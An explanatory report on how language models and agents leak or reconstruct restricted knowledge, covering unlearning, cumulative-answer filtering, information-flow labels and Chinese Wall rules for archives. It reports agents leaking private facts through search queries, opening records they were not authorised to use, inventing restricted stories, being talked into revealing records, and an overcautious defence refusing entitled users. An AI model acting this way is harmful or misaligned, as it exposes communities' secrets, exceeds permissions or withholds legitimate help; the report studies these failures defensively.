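Logic does not determine which of these choices is best, and the choice may disadvantage people other than those who hold the secret. If a clan's restricted fact can be deduced from a town history and another family's public genealogy, protecting it means restricting access to part of the history or part of the genealogy, and the clan's custodians have no authority over either.

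### Can a model combine facts from separate training documents?

*Connecting the Dots*, a 2024 study, tested whether a model could infer something that no single training document revealed. The researchers gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the city's distance or direction from a place at least 2,000 km away, so no single statement identified the city.

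Afterwards, the model could often say which city was City 50337, which country it was in and what people ate there, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. Across ten training runs, it consistently beat a baseline that allowed for answers it might have given by chance. In other tasks, models worked out whether a coin was biased from individual flips and described a mathematical function from examples of its outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both. But *Connecting the Dots* (2024) calls the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complex structures.

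The city test was easier for the model than rebuilding a community's secret would be, for two reasons. The model had thousands of clues for each city, and it had already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to match a new label to a familiar place. A community's secret might have three clues, and the model would have learned nothing about the answer beforehand.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, tested something closer to that case. They trained models on simple facts about invented people, for example that one person was born in 2000 and another in the same year, and then asked for the second person's birth year. Llama 2 13B learned the separate facts but could not combine them. It gave the right year 5% of the time, the same as guessing among the 20 possible years, and scored 50–52% on yes-or-no questions,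 also about chance. Putting the related facts next to each other in the training data barely helped.

When the researchers put the same facts in the prompt, the model scored between 84.7% and 100%, so it could do the reasoning but did not combine the two facts without that help. Newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer may recall the facts one at a time and then combine them. Hu and colleagues trained a model to do this, which helped it compare two birth years but did not help with facts that linked one person to another.

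Later results are also mixed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, but not on any of their replies. One of them, Pangolin, always replied in German. When GPT-4o was then shown a conversation with replies in German and asked for its name, it often answered "Pangolin". It mostly failed to name the other two. For one of these, which used words beginning with vowels, GPT-4o was less likely to give the chatbot's name after seeing sample replies than before.

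Models can also describe patterns in their own training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that a model trained on examples of insecure code could identify the code it wrote as insecure, though none of the examples labelled code that way.

These results show that removing every document that states a secret may not stop a model from learning it. They do not show that models often make inferences across documents. The clearest successes involve either many clues or a striking pattern. The models tested are also older than those now in use, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models can do.

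### Facts that survive unlearning through their neighbours

Unlearning faces the same difficulty, because a model that no longer states a fact may still hold others that imply it. Wu and colleagues taught four models about their invented family, then tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. A method succeeded if it removed at least 80% of the facts in a minimal set needed to stop the relationship being deduced, and kept at least 80% of everything else. No method achieved this on average. The one that removed the largest share of the required facts kept only 77% of the others.

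The damage was also concentrated among facts related to the secret. With the two larger models, the simplest method kept more than 80% of people's birthplaces, birth years and jobs, but only about 60% of family relationships. If a community asked a developer to remove one fact about a family, the model might therefore lose much of its other accurate information about that family.

With real facts, one often makes another likely without proving it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) took this into account in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. They chose 200 facts that each of two models already knew, drawn from a database built largely from Wikipedia, and applied five unlearning methods. They then questioned each model about related facts, up to three steps away, and gave the answers to another model, which scored from 0 to 5 how confidently someone could infer the forgotten fact.

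In one case, a model had apparently lost the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. But it still linked the firm to a property company and identified that company as the owner of Brookfield Place, so the judge could infer the lost fact. The inference is an informed guess, since a firm can work for a company without designing all its buildings.

In most tests, the unlearning methods looked at least 20% less effective once the judge could use related facts. One method appeared to reduce the judge's scores by 71.5% when the judge considered only the forgotten fact, but by 51.6% when it was also given the surrounding facts. In another test, the reduction fell from 18% to 1%. The judge's scores correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on a sample of 50 facts, though people sometimes overlooked connections in large collections and the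 judge sometimes missed steps.

Ruling out guesses of this kind requires a stricter condition than the one about deductive closure. A user who is 95% sure of a secret has not deduced it, but few custodians would think they had kept it secret. Wei and colleagues count a fact as unlearned only if its inference score stays below a chosen limit.

### Six ways to ask indirectly

Most earlier tests of indirect questions used chains, in which one fact leads to the next. Qian, Zhang and colleagues added five other kinds of reasoning in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026). Answering a question might require applying a general rule to a particular case, recognising another name for the same thing, finding something that meets several conditions, eliminating the alternatives, or reasoning backwards from a false consequence. They tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion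 weights, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books.

They measured forgetting as

forget quality = 100 × (1 − accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

If a model answered 80 questions correctly before unlearning and 20 afterwards, its forget quality would be 75. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the unwanted material, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

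| Method | Direct | Chain | Other name | Elimination | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in reverse | 72.0 | 82.8 | 69.1 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

The task-vector method removed about 60% of the model's correct answers to direct questions and chains, but about a third or less when questions required elimination or backward reasoning. A developer who tested only direct questions and chains would therefore overestimate how much the method removed. RMU had almost the opposite pattern on elimination, so no single kind of indirect question reliably tests every method. After unlearning with one method not in the table, the model became more accurate on some indirect questions. Qian and colleagues could also often recover forgotten answers without giving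 the model any new information, and answers to indirect questions were often easier to recover than answers to direct ones.

Some of the leaks in these figures are only partial. One question asks on which continent a person held citizenship, when the model is supposed to have forgotten that the country was France. The answer "Europe" shows that the model can still use the fact, but the user still has dozens of countries to choose from. Several such answers together could narrow the choice to one country.

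### Removing the supporting facts

If related facts can restore a secret, a developer could remove those facts too. Wang, Niu and colleagues tried this in September 2026 with two newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. They chose 100 facts about Harry Potter characters, each supported by many other facts. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley must be siblings because they have the same parents.

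The researchers compared three approaches: removing only the chosen facts, removing every supporting fact they had found as well, and removing just enough supporting facts to break every derivation they had found. For the third approach, they used a minimum cut, a standard calculation that finds the set of removals with the lowest total weight that blocks every route between two points in a network. They weighted each fact by the model's confidence in it.

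The table shows the results for one unlearning method. "Broken" measures how much the method weakened the supporting derivations, where 1 would mean it broke them completely. "Neighbours kept" is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Gemma: broken | Gemma: neighbours kept | Qwen: broken | Qwen: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen facts only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 0.555 | 94.8% |
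| All supporting facts too | 0.999 | 19.6% | 0.947 | 61.3% |
| Minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 0.883 | 89.1% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut had most of the effect of removing everything, with much less damage. On Gemma, it left much of the support in place, while removing everything erased most of the model's nearby knowledge.

A cut also works only on derivations that somebody has found. To find them, Wang and colleagues asked each model about related facts and looked for further names in its internal states. They found 1,376 valid derivations in Gemma this way, and 2,794 when they searched a map of the books' facts that they had prepared for testing. A community could not prepare such a map of its secrets without writing them down. The method also got weaker as the number of facts to remove grew. On Qwen, the average score for broken derivations was 0.99 with 50 facts, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73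 with 200.

### Why checking one answer at a time is not enough

Many systems filter each answer before the user sees it. The filter can check whether that answer reveals the secret, but the payroll example shows that answers which each pass can still reveal the secret together. Making the filter stricter does not solve this.

Suppose the secret is a single digit, 7. A clerk picks another digit at random, say 5, and gives it out in one answer. In another answer, the clerk gives the last digit of 7 + 5, which is 2. Someone who sees only one of these answers learns nothing about the secret, because the 5 was random and any secret digit could have produced the 2. Someone who sees both can work out that the secret is 7, because it is the only digit that gives a sum ending in 2 when added to 5.

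Mutual information, the measure that Deeb and Roger used to define removal, gives the general rule. If S is the secret and A₁ to Aₙ are the answers, then

I(S; A₁, …, Aₙ) = I(S; A₁) + I(S; A₂ | A₁) + … + I(S; Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

Each term after the first measures what an answer reveals to someone who already has the earlier answers. A filter that checks the second answer alone measures I(S; A₂) instead of I(S; A₂ | A₁). In the digit example, each answer alone reveals nothing, yet together they reveal the whole secret, so no limit on what each answer reveals alone can limit the total.

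A series of replies can also reveal restricted knowledge, even if each reply reveals only a little. If a question has 1,000 possible answers and each reply rules out half of those remaining, ten replies are enough to leave one.

A system could keep a record of what it has told each user and check every new answer against that record. This would catch the payroll manager, but it changes the rule. The manager can get whichever total they ask for first, and the other then becomes restricted, so a harmless question can block an answer the manager needs later. The record also leaves out what the user learned from books, conversations with relatives or answers given to a different account.

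Refusals can also reveal the secret. Suppose an assistant truthfully says "no" when a user names the wrong person and refuses to answer when the user names the right one. Anyone who notices this pattern can read a refusal as "yes". To avoid this, the assistant must decide whether to refuse based on the question alone, so it must refuse many questions whose answers would have been harmless.

### Forgotten material can come back as text

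Unlearning and data filtering change what is in a model's weights, but not what the model can do with text in its prompt. If W is what the model still knows and P is the text in the prompt, the secret stays out of reach only if it is not in Cn(W ∪ P), the set of everything that follows from W and P together. The developer controls W, but users and search tools supply P.

Shumailov and colleagues named this problem "ununlearning" in a 2024 paper that Qian and colleagues cite. The evidence for it is strong. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models and the model Hu and colleagues tested both did far better once the relevant text was in the prompt. A capable model needs much less than the full text, and may need only a few permitted facts that nobody had previously put together.

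This matters less for a secret than for hazardous knowledge. When custodians want to keep a song from the wrong people, a model does not leak the words to a user who pastes them in, because that user already has them. The custodians might still object to the model translating or interpreting the words, since the right to explain a song may belong to someone else. Secrecy is at greater risk when the user supplies only fragments, or when a search tool finds text the user has never seen.

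### A leak or an independent discovery?

When a model produces knowledge that people had kept to themselves, they may reasonably suspect a leak. A dispute over an enzyme discovery shows how hard it can be to establish whether there was one.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had found a previously unknown system of enzymes while searching the DNA of viruses that attack bacteria. The company compared the system's layout to that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the company said Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours.

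Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already been studying the same enzymes for four years. Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) that the team had often used Claude in that work and had given it important findings. Mestre suspected that the discovery had drawn on those findings. Unpublished research comes with a familiar holder-specific restriction, since a team normally decides who hears its results first.

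Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' reprint of a New York Times story, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Hunt (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that by October Mestre was calling the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

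The match alone cannot decide between these accounts. How far it should raise anyone's suspicion depends on how likely it would have been without a leak:

odds of a leak after the match = odds before × (chance of a match with a leak / chance of a match without one)

The enzymes exist in nature and their sequences were in databases, so two competent searches could both find them. If one independent search in ten would have found the same system, the match would raise the odds of a leak at most tenfold. If Claude had produced a random ten-digit number from the team's notes, the chance of a coincidence would be one in ten billion, and copying would be almost the only explanation. For the same reason, a repeated mistake or an odd invented label is better evidence of copying than a correct result.

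Other evidence could help more. Anthropic's records might show what went into Claude's training, who could open the team's conversations and what instructions the agents received. Someone could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the team first shared its findings. Anthropic controls most of this evidence, so outsiders largely have to rely on its account.

The distinction matters more for deciding who is at fault than for keeping the knowledge secret. The law of confidence does not bind someone who discovers the same information independently, but either way the original holders no longer decide who knows it.

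### What can be derived and what cannot

Technical facts are hard to restrict permanently, because anyone with the same data can find them again. Salaries and family relationships can also be worked out from enough connected facts. The contents of a restricted story, however, cannot be worked out from general knowledge. If no copy or description is available, even a more capable model cannot reconstruct its words.

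Restricted knowledge is easier to guess when there are fewer possibilities. A song of 100 words has too many possible versions to guess. But if everyone knows that a restricted event took place at one of eight waterholes, a random guess has a one in eight chance of being right, and someone who can rule out seven has found the place. A secret name chosen from a short public list can also be guessed or found by elimination, even if the choice was arbitrary.

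A model can often work out facts about a story even when it can't work out the story's contents. A dated photograph, a traveller's diary and a list of landowners might together reveal where a ceremony took place, who led it and which family had the right to perform it. Custodians may consider those facts as sensitive as the story's words. A model can also combine quoted fragments without deducing anything, for example when a book review quotes one verse of a song and a blog quotes another.

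Custodians and developers therefore need different protections for the two kinds of knowledge. For the words of a song, it makes sense to focus on finding and controlling copies, since the words cannot be recovered without them. Removing every explicit statement of a location or a family connection may achieve little while the facts it can be inferred from remain public.

### When a model invents a secret

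A model that does not know a restricted story may still make up a version when asked for it. It has learned from thousands of other stories and can write a convincing imitation, with suitable ancestors and places. The imitation reveals nothing restricted, so the model would pass a test that checks only for leaks.

An invented story can do harm because people may believe it. A young person trying to reconnect with their family could learn an invented tradition as their own, and a journalist or another website might repeat it. Later models could then be trained on those copies. People might also think that the community had disclosed the story, or that one of its members had betrayed the community by sharing it.

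Custodians cannot easily correct a false version of a restricted story. If they publicly deny each false version, people may take their silence about another version as confirmation. Explaining what is wrong with a version could reveal part of the real story. They may have to say only that they do not discuss such matters, which leaves the false version in circulation.

To prevent this, a model could say that it has no reliable account and suggest whom to ask, without guessing at the contents. Developers would have to test for that behaviour separately, because removing a story from the training data does not stop a model from making one up.

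## What limits leakage when models and agents combine information?

Computer scientists wrote rules for combined information long before language models existed. Some rules restrict everything that people or programs make from a restricted file. Others limit which combinations of individually permitted files one person may see, which matters when those files together reveal a secret.

### Labels that rise with the information

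In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out rules for military computers that held files with different levels of secrecy. Each file has a label with a level, such as "confidential" or "secret", and a set of categories, such as the projects it concerns. Each person has a clearance with the same two parts. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) summarises the rules. The first, known as "no read up", lets a person read a file only if their clearance is high enough and covers all the file's categories. The second, "no write down", lets a person or program write to a file only if the file's label is at least as restrictive as the labels of everything that went into the new text. Without the second rule, an officer could read a secret report and paste it into a file that anyone can open.

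Dorothy Denning generalised this into a lattice, which *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes as a set of security classes with permitted directions of flow. When a program combines several sources, the result takes on all their restrictions:

label(result) = every restriction on any source

Suppose an assistant summarises a recording restricted to women and a story restricted to one family. The summary is labelled {women, family}, so a woman of the family may read it but her brother may not.

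Labels only rise, which causes a problem researchers call label creep. After the woman's assistant has read the recording, everything it writes carries the women's label, including a note to her brother that lunch is at noon. Somebody has to decide when a text reveals nothing restricted and may have a lower label, a step called declassification.

Labels also don't stop the mosaic effect. If two files are open to everyone, a document that combines them is open to everyone too, even if it reveals a secret that neither file reveals alone.

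### Noninterference

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter test. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees:

what B sees when A acts = what B sees when A does nothing

For an archive, the brother's screen should look the same whether or not the women have added any recordings. The system fails this test if a new recording changes even a search suggestion, a count of results or the wording of a refusal on his screen. Retrieval with permissions can pass, as long as the software selects the permitted items before it searches.

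Few useful systems can satisfy noninterference everywhere. The payroll total in the earlier example depends on Priya's salary, so under noninterference the company could not give the manager even one total. The company would have to make an exception for totals, and two totals released this way would together reveal the salary. Noninterference also cannot prevent anyone from combining two open files, because no restricted file affects what the reader sees.

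### Two files that are forbidden together

Brewer and Nash described a system for enforcing the Chinese Wall policy, under which a financial analyst with inside knowledge of one company should not advise its competitor. The system groups files by company and puts competing companies in the same conflict class. A new analyst may open any company's files, and her first choice within a conflict class determines which files the system then closes to her. If she opens Oil Company A's files, she can no longer open those of Oil Company B, but she can still open a bank's because the bank is not a competitor. When Brewer and Nash wrote, the UK Stock Exchange's version of the policy had the force of law.

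An archive could use the same rule to prevent a mosaic. In an invented case, a community keeps secret the place where it held a ceremony in 1931. A missionary's diary lists where the families camped each week but never mentions the ceremony. A school register notes that pupils were away for a ceremony in the second week of May but does not say where. Anyone may read either file, but a person who reads both can work out the place, so the archive puts the two files in one conflict class.

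| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Ruth opens the diary | allow |
| Ruth opens the register | deny |
| Sam opens the register | allow |
| Sam opens the diary | deny |
| Ruth copies the diary into a folder that Sam can read | deny |

Ruth and Sam have the same rights at the start, and neither file is restricted. What they may read next depends on what they have read, so the function h needs another variable:

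h(person, item, purpose, occasion, items already seen) = allow or deny

Brewer and Nash argue that Bell and LaPadula's labels cannot express this policy. If a manager asks whether an analyst can take over a sick colleague's client, the labels do not show what the analyst has already read. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, responded with a way to enforce the policy using a lattice. The policy's rule about writing is severe, because an analyst who has read two companies' confidential files cannot write to either. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, relaxed this rule by letting the conflict classes change as information moves, so the system builds new walls instead of forbidding most writing.

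The policy suits competing companies better than it suits mosaics. Brewer and Nash designed it to prevent conflicts of interest and explicitly set aside the problem of inference. If a secret could be inferred only from three files together, a reader could safely see any two, but putting the files in one conflict class would limit each reader to one. A family historian who needed both the diary and the register for another purpose would also be denied one of them. The policy also doesn't stop Ruth and Sam from telling each other what they have read.

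A language model makes the information barrier harder to build. If a developer trains one model on both the diary and the register, every user gets a model that already contains information from both. The archive would have to keep both files out of the model's training data, give the model only one of them in any conversation with Ruth, and keep the model's notes about her separate from its notes about Sam.

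### The mosaic argument in secrecy law

Governments use the mosaic effect as a reason to withhold records. The legal scholar David Pozen published the first detailed study of the argument in 2005. FreeGovInfo's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”* gives his definition, which is that items of little or no use on their own can become significant when combined because the combination shows how they are related. The argument usually comes up when someone requests records under the US Freedom of Information Act. An agency may concede that a document looks harmless but refuse to release it because an enemy could combine it with others.

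Senior Circuit Judge Williams writes in an opinion that the FBI had tested the idea by 1982. That year its director, William Webster, published an article about Operation Mosaic, an exercise involving seemingly innocuous information that the bureau had released under the act. Courts have accepted the reasoning too. A ruling quoted in emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* repeats the Supreme Court's line from CIA v. Sims that what seems "trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone with a broader view. According to Just Security, the government has used the argument more often since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

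Critics object that the mosaic theory can justify withholding almost anything. Any document might do harm when combined with others, and the agency can say that identifying those others would itself do harm. A judge then has no way to show that the agency is wrong. In an abstract reposted by Resource Connection (2005), Pozen calls the theory "essentially valid" but says agencies have applied it in unfalsifiable ways that invite abuse. He wants judges to examine such claims more closely. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) similarly accepts the theory as a fact about the world but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. Charles Davis, a specialist in public records, told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough for governments to use it to justify nondisclosure.

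The objection also applies to archives. A museum that closed every photograph because somebody might combine it with something else would be practising what Thieberger and colleagues call the new protectionism. It would be more reasonable to ask the museum to prevent a particular combination. The custodians of the 1931 ceremony could tell the archivist to keep the diary and the register apart without explaining why, since a Chinese Wall requires only a list of the files to separate. But a curious archivist could open both files and work out the reason.

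### What a research agent's searches reveal

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search. If it reads private files and then searches the web, its queries may reveal private information to the search company. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures this leakage with 1,001 research tasks. Most tasks are a series of questions that alternate between a company's private documents and public web pages, with each answer needed for the next question. The companies' documents are synthetic.

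In one example, an agent searches the web twice to find out how much online traffic to a shop called Lee's Market grew in 2020. Its third search, for its next question, includes the figure 15%. Someone who sees all three queries can guess that the shop's traffic grew by 15%, even though that fact is not in any single query.

The researchers gave another model the complete list of an agent's queries, but not the private documents, the agent's reasoning or its final answer. This observer tried to work out what the documents said, and a task counted as a leak if it got at least one private fact fully or partly right. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 34.0% of tasks leaked. A prompt warning the agent about leaks reduced this only to 25.5%, and its effect varied widely among the six models tested.

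Gurung and colleagues then trained the small model in two ways. They first rewarded it only for finding the right documents. In the second version, they added a penalty based on a classifier's estimate, P, of the probability that a set of queries leaks something. The penalty is the larger of two costs:

direct cost = max(0, P(new queries) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(new and earlier queries) − max(P(earlier queries), 0.5))

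Suppose P is 0.3 for the new queries, 0.4 for the earlier ones and 0.9 for all of them together. The direct cost is zero, but the mosaic cost is 0.4. The training therefore penalises the information the new queries add to what the observer already has, which a filter that checks each query alone would miss.

| Version of the model | Tasks completed | Tasks that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
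| Trained for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained for the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with all names removed from queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training for the task alone made leaks more common, partly because the agent searched more. Privacy training removed most of the leaks and lowered task success by about one percentage point. The privacy-trained agent made more web queries per task than the original model (5.1 instead of 3.8), but it named the company in 16.8% of them instead of 42.9%.

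The leak rate also depends on which model acts as the observer. When Claude Opus 4.7 was the observer and judge on 100 of the tasks, it found leaks in 14.3% of the privacy-trained model's tasks, compared with 7.3% for the observer that had supplied the training labels. The tests covered only three companies, and the researchers trained no model with more than 7 billion weights. An archive with even one place to keep secret could not accept either rate. It could avoid the problem by preventing an assistant from searching the web after the assistant has read restricted records.

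### Secrets passed between agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents. For instance, one might read a patient's file while another books appointments. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (October 2026), Ogundoyin and Ikram examined what happens when an agent that is allowed to know something passes it to one that is not. They ran 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law, with two to ten agents, and tracked one protected fact in each.

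The number and arrangement of agents hardly changed how often the fact leaked somewhere (61–63% of scenarios), but they did change who received it. When the group was larger than the original two agents, the fact reached at least one added agent in 35–50% of scenarios, even when nobody attacked the system and each agent was only trying to do its job. The software that connected the agents mattered even more. In a separate comparison of eight such programs, leakage ranged from 0.29% to 43.38%.

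Ogundoyin and Ikram then built RECONS, a filter that applies holder-specific restrictions to every message. It detects protected facts, checks whether the recipient may have them, and replaces or rewrites only those the recipient may not have.

| Filter | Forbidden facts that still got through | Permitted facts that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every detected fact | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

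Without a filter, 96.7% of the forbidden facts leaked. RECONS blocked about as many as the blunt method and kept far more of what recipients were allowed to know. But there is little evidence that it keeps more permitted facts, because only 10 of the 405 test scenarios contained a fact that someone was permitted to receive. The study did not measure whether the agents still completed their tasks.

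Of the remaining leaks, 95.5% were facts the filter had missed. It did worst with facts whose sensitivity depends on their meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, and let 55.7% of those through. Restricted stories would belong to this group, since the form of a sentence doesn't show that it is about a women's ceremony.

The researchers also ran 179,098 tests for mosaics, cases where someone could work out a protected fact from messages that did not state it, including by pooling what two agents had seen. They confirmed none. This is some evidence that agents leak mostly by repeating protected facts, but many of the facts tested were items such as account numbers, which nobody could deduce from a conversation. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite 2025 work by Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal in which an observer combined harmless answers from several agents to work out facts that none of them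 had stated.

### Telling an agent what it may open

An agent can also reveal restricted information to fill a blank in a form. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents that applied for jobs, returned purchases, booked travel and completed medical forms. The user supplied a summary that lacked one item the form required. The agent could find that item in other records, such as the user's account history, but the user had not authorised it to use those records. The form also encouraged the agent to add optional details.

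The researchers compared three sets of instructions, using three agent programs and several models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The first set contained no privacy guidance. The second advised the agent that the summary should normally be enough. The third listed which sources the agent could open and which fields it could submit, and told it to leave the other fields blank.

| Instructions | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with no unauthorised disclosure |
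|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 41.1% or 52.8% | 10.3% |
| Advice | 38.3% | 20.8% |
| Explicit restrictions | 29.8% | 23.3% |

The study gives both figures for task completion without guidance. Compared with either figure, explicit restrictions lowered task success considerably, and they produced only slightly more clean results than advice did. The restrictions and the advice were both just text in the agent's prompt. Agents could still access the other records and often opened them anyway.

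Checking the form before submission worked better. A separate model compared each field with the user's summary and cleared any optional field that contained information not in the summary. In tests with three models, this removed more than 96% of the unauthorised disclosure and left task success at 65.0%. The checking model could not clear required fields, where GPT 5.4 sometimes put private details.

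A check at the end also comes after the agent has read the records. Cheong and colleagues point out that human approval has the same problem, because by the time the user sees a completed form, the private information is already in the agent's working text and could affect what it does next. They suggest that people approve access to sources during the task. For an archive, that means asking a custodian before an assistant opens the second file.

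### Labels that software enforces

Information-flow control applies the older labelling rules to agents. The agent's working text has a label that becomes stricter when the agent reads something restricted. Software outside the model checks this label before the agent sends anything. *SPA* (2026) describes an earlier system, FIDES, that has separate labels for secrecy and trustworthiness. According to Ogundoyin and Ikram, FIDES blocked every violation in a standard test of agents that read documents containing hidden malicious instructions.

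Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, designed a system called FlowSeal for people who try to talk an agent into revealing someone's private records. It works in four steps:

1. Each private record has a label that names its owner.
2. When the agent reads a record, the software marks the agent's working text as containing it. A summary of two records needs permission from both owners.
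3. When the agent tries to send or write anything to an outsider, the software stops it and asks a separate model whether the text reveals anything from those records.
4. If it does, the software blocks the message unless the owner consents.

The agent cannot skip the check, even if it misunderstands its task. Across eight kinds of attack, agents using FlowSeal leaked 0–3.3% of the private items. They completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five defences that used other methods. Each run cost about two cents more than a run with no defence.

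The separate model is essential because of label creep. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agents completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that approved every such message, about 25% of the private items leaked in one type of attack. The formal guarantee therefore holds only if the model judges correctly. The researchers also warn that someone could spread a fact across several messages that each look harmless, an example of the mosaic effect.

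FlowSeal was also too cautious. When the owner was willing to consent, the information reached the recipient in only 32.7% of cases, compared with 61–86% for the other defences in that test. Its agents also asked for consent less often. An archive that used FlowSeal might protect restricted information but refuse many people who have a right to it.

### Custodians who approve combinations

A custodian can judge a combination that no written rule covers. She may know that the diary and the register together reveal a place, and may be willing to show both to one reader but not another. Software can make her decision binding. In *APPA* (2026), a designated authority can allow a blocked action to go ahead, within powers that people set in advance. The model cannot forge a ruling or extend those powers. Custodians could use the same arrangement to let an archivist approve routine requests and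 decide the rest themselves.

Custodians could not approve every combination in advance. An archive with 1,000 items has 499,500 possible pairs, and at five minutes each, one person would need about 20 years of full-time work to review them. There are also more than 166 million sets of three. Custodians would have to concentrate on a few sensitive subjects, or decide when someone asks for the second file of a pair.

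Even that becomes difficult when many people use an assistant. A custodian who gets three requests a month can think about each one and phone a relative, but if she gets 300 a day, she will either approve them without thinking or stop answering. She may also lack the right to see one of the files, for instance if it belongs to another clan. The two clans' custodians would then have to decide together.

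### Logs and sanctions

Custodians can inspect a log of who opened which item and when. A simple program could compare the log with their list of sensitive pairs and alert them when one person had opened both items in a pair. The program needs only item numbers, so nobody has to read the restricted text. In a small archive, custodians might also notice that a visitor was gradually collecting everything about one place.

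A long log helps with a system that remembers a great deal, because a user may open the diary in March and the register two years later. It helps less when there are many users, because two cousins can each open one file and a stranger can create two accounts. An archive could use a model to look for suspicious patterns across everyone's conversations, but that model would then hold all the pieces and be well placed to rebuild the secrets itself.

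Sanctions depend on finding the person responsible. Elders can stop teaching someone who breaks a confidence, a firm can dismiss an analyst, and a court can punish a witness. The student, the analyst and the witness all know the rule and have something to lose. An anonymous chatbot user may have no relationship with the community and no idea that the rule exists.

Easy inference also makes blame harder to assign. A researcher who spends six months comparing diaries and registers to find a secret place is clearly acting on purpose, but a tourist who asks an assistant about the history of a waterhole might get the same answer in ten seconds without wanting it. Threatening the tourist with a penalty would achieve little, so it makes more sense to hold the assistant's operator responsible. A contract could let the archive withdraw its records if the operator combines them with others against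 the custodians' instructions, although neither kind of penalty can make people forget what they have learned.

### Small collections and recordings left undigitised

An archive can reduce the number of possible combinations by keeping its collections apart. A collection of 300 items contains 44,850 pairs. If the archive divides it into ten collections of 30, each with its own assistant, the assistants can combine only 4,350 pairs in total. They must also have separate memories, or a note from one conversation could let an assistant combine items from different collections.

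Separation protects against accidental combinations more than deliberate ones, because a user can copy text from one assistant to another. An assistant may also supply the missing information from its training data. Separation also makes archives less useful to the people they should serve. Michael Aird compared photographs from different collections and discovered that a museum had wrongly placed a Brisbane man in Western Australia. A woman looking for her family may likewise need records from several collections.

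Refusing to digitise a recording is the strongest of these safeguards. A model cannot read a tape on a shelf, and a person who wants to hear it has to visit and ask, regardless of the number of users or the price of computing. Refusing is also the hardest safeguard to reverse, because old tapes become fragile, as the cassettes of women's songs did before PARADISEC digitised them.

As an option between the two, archives can copy a tape to a computer with no internet connection, without making a transcript or searchable description. The recording survives, and custodians can still decide who hears it. But if the diary and the register are already online, keeping the recording offline will not stop a model from working out where the ceremony took place.
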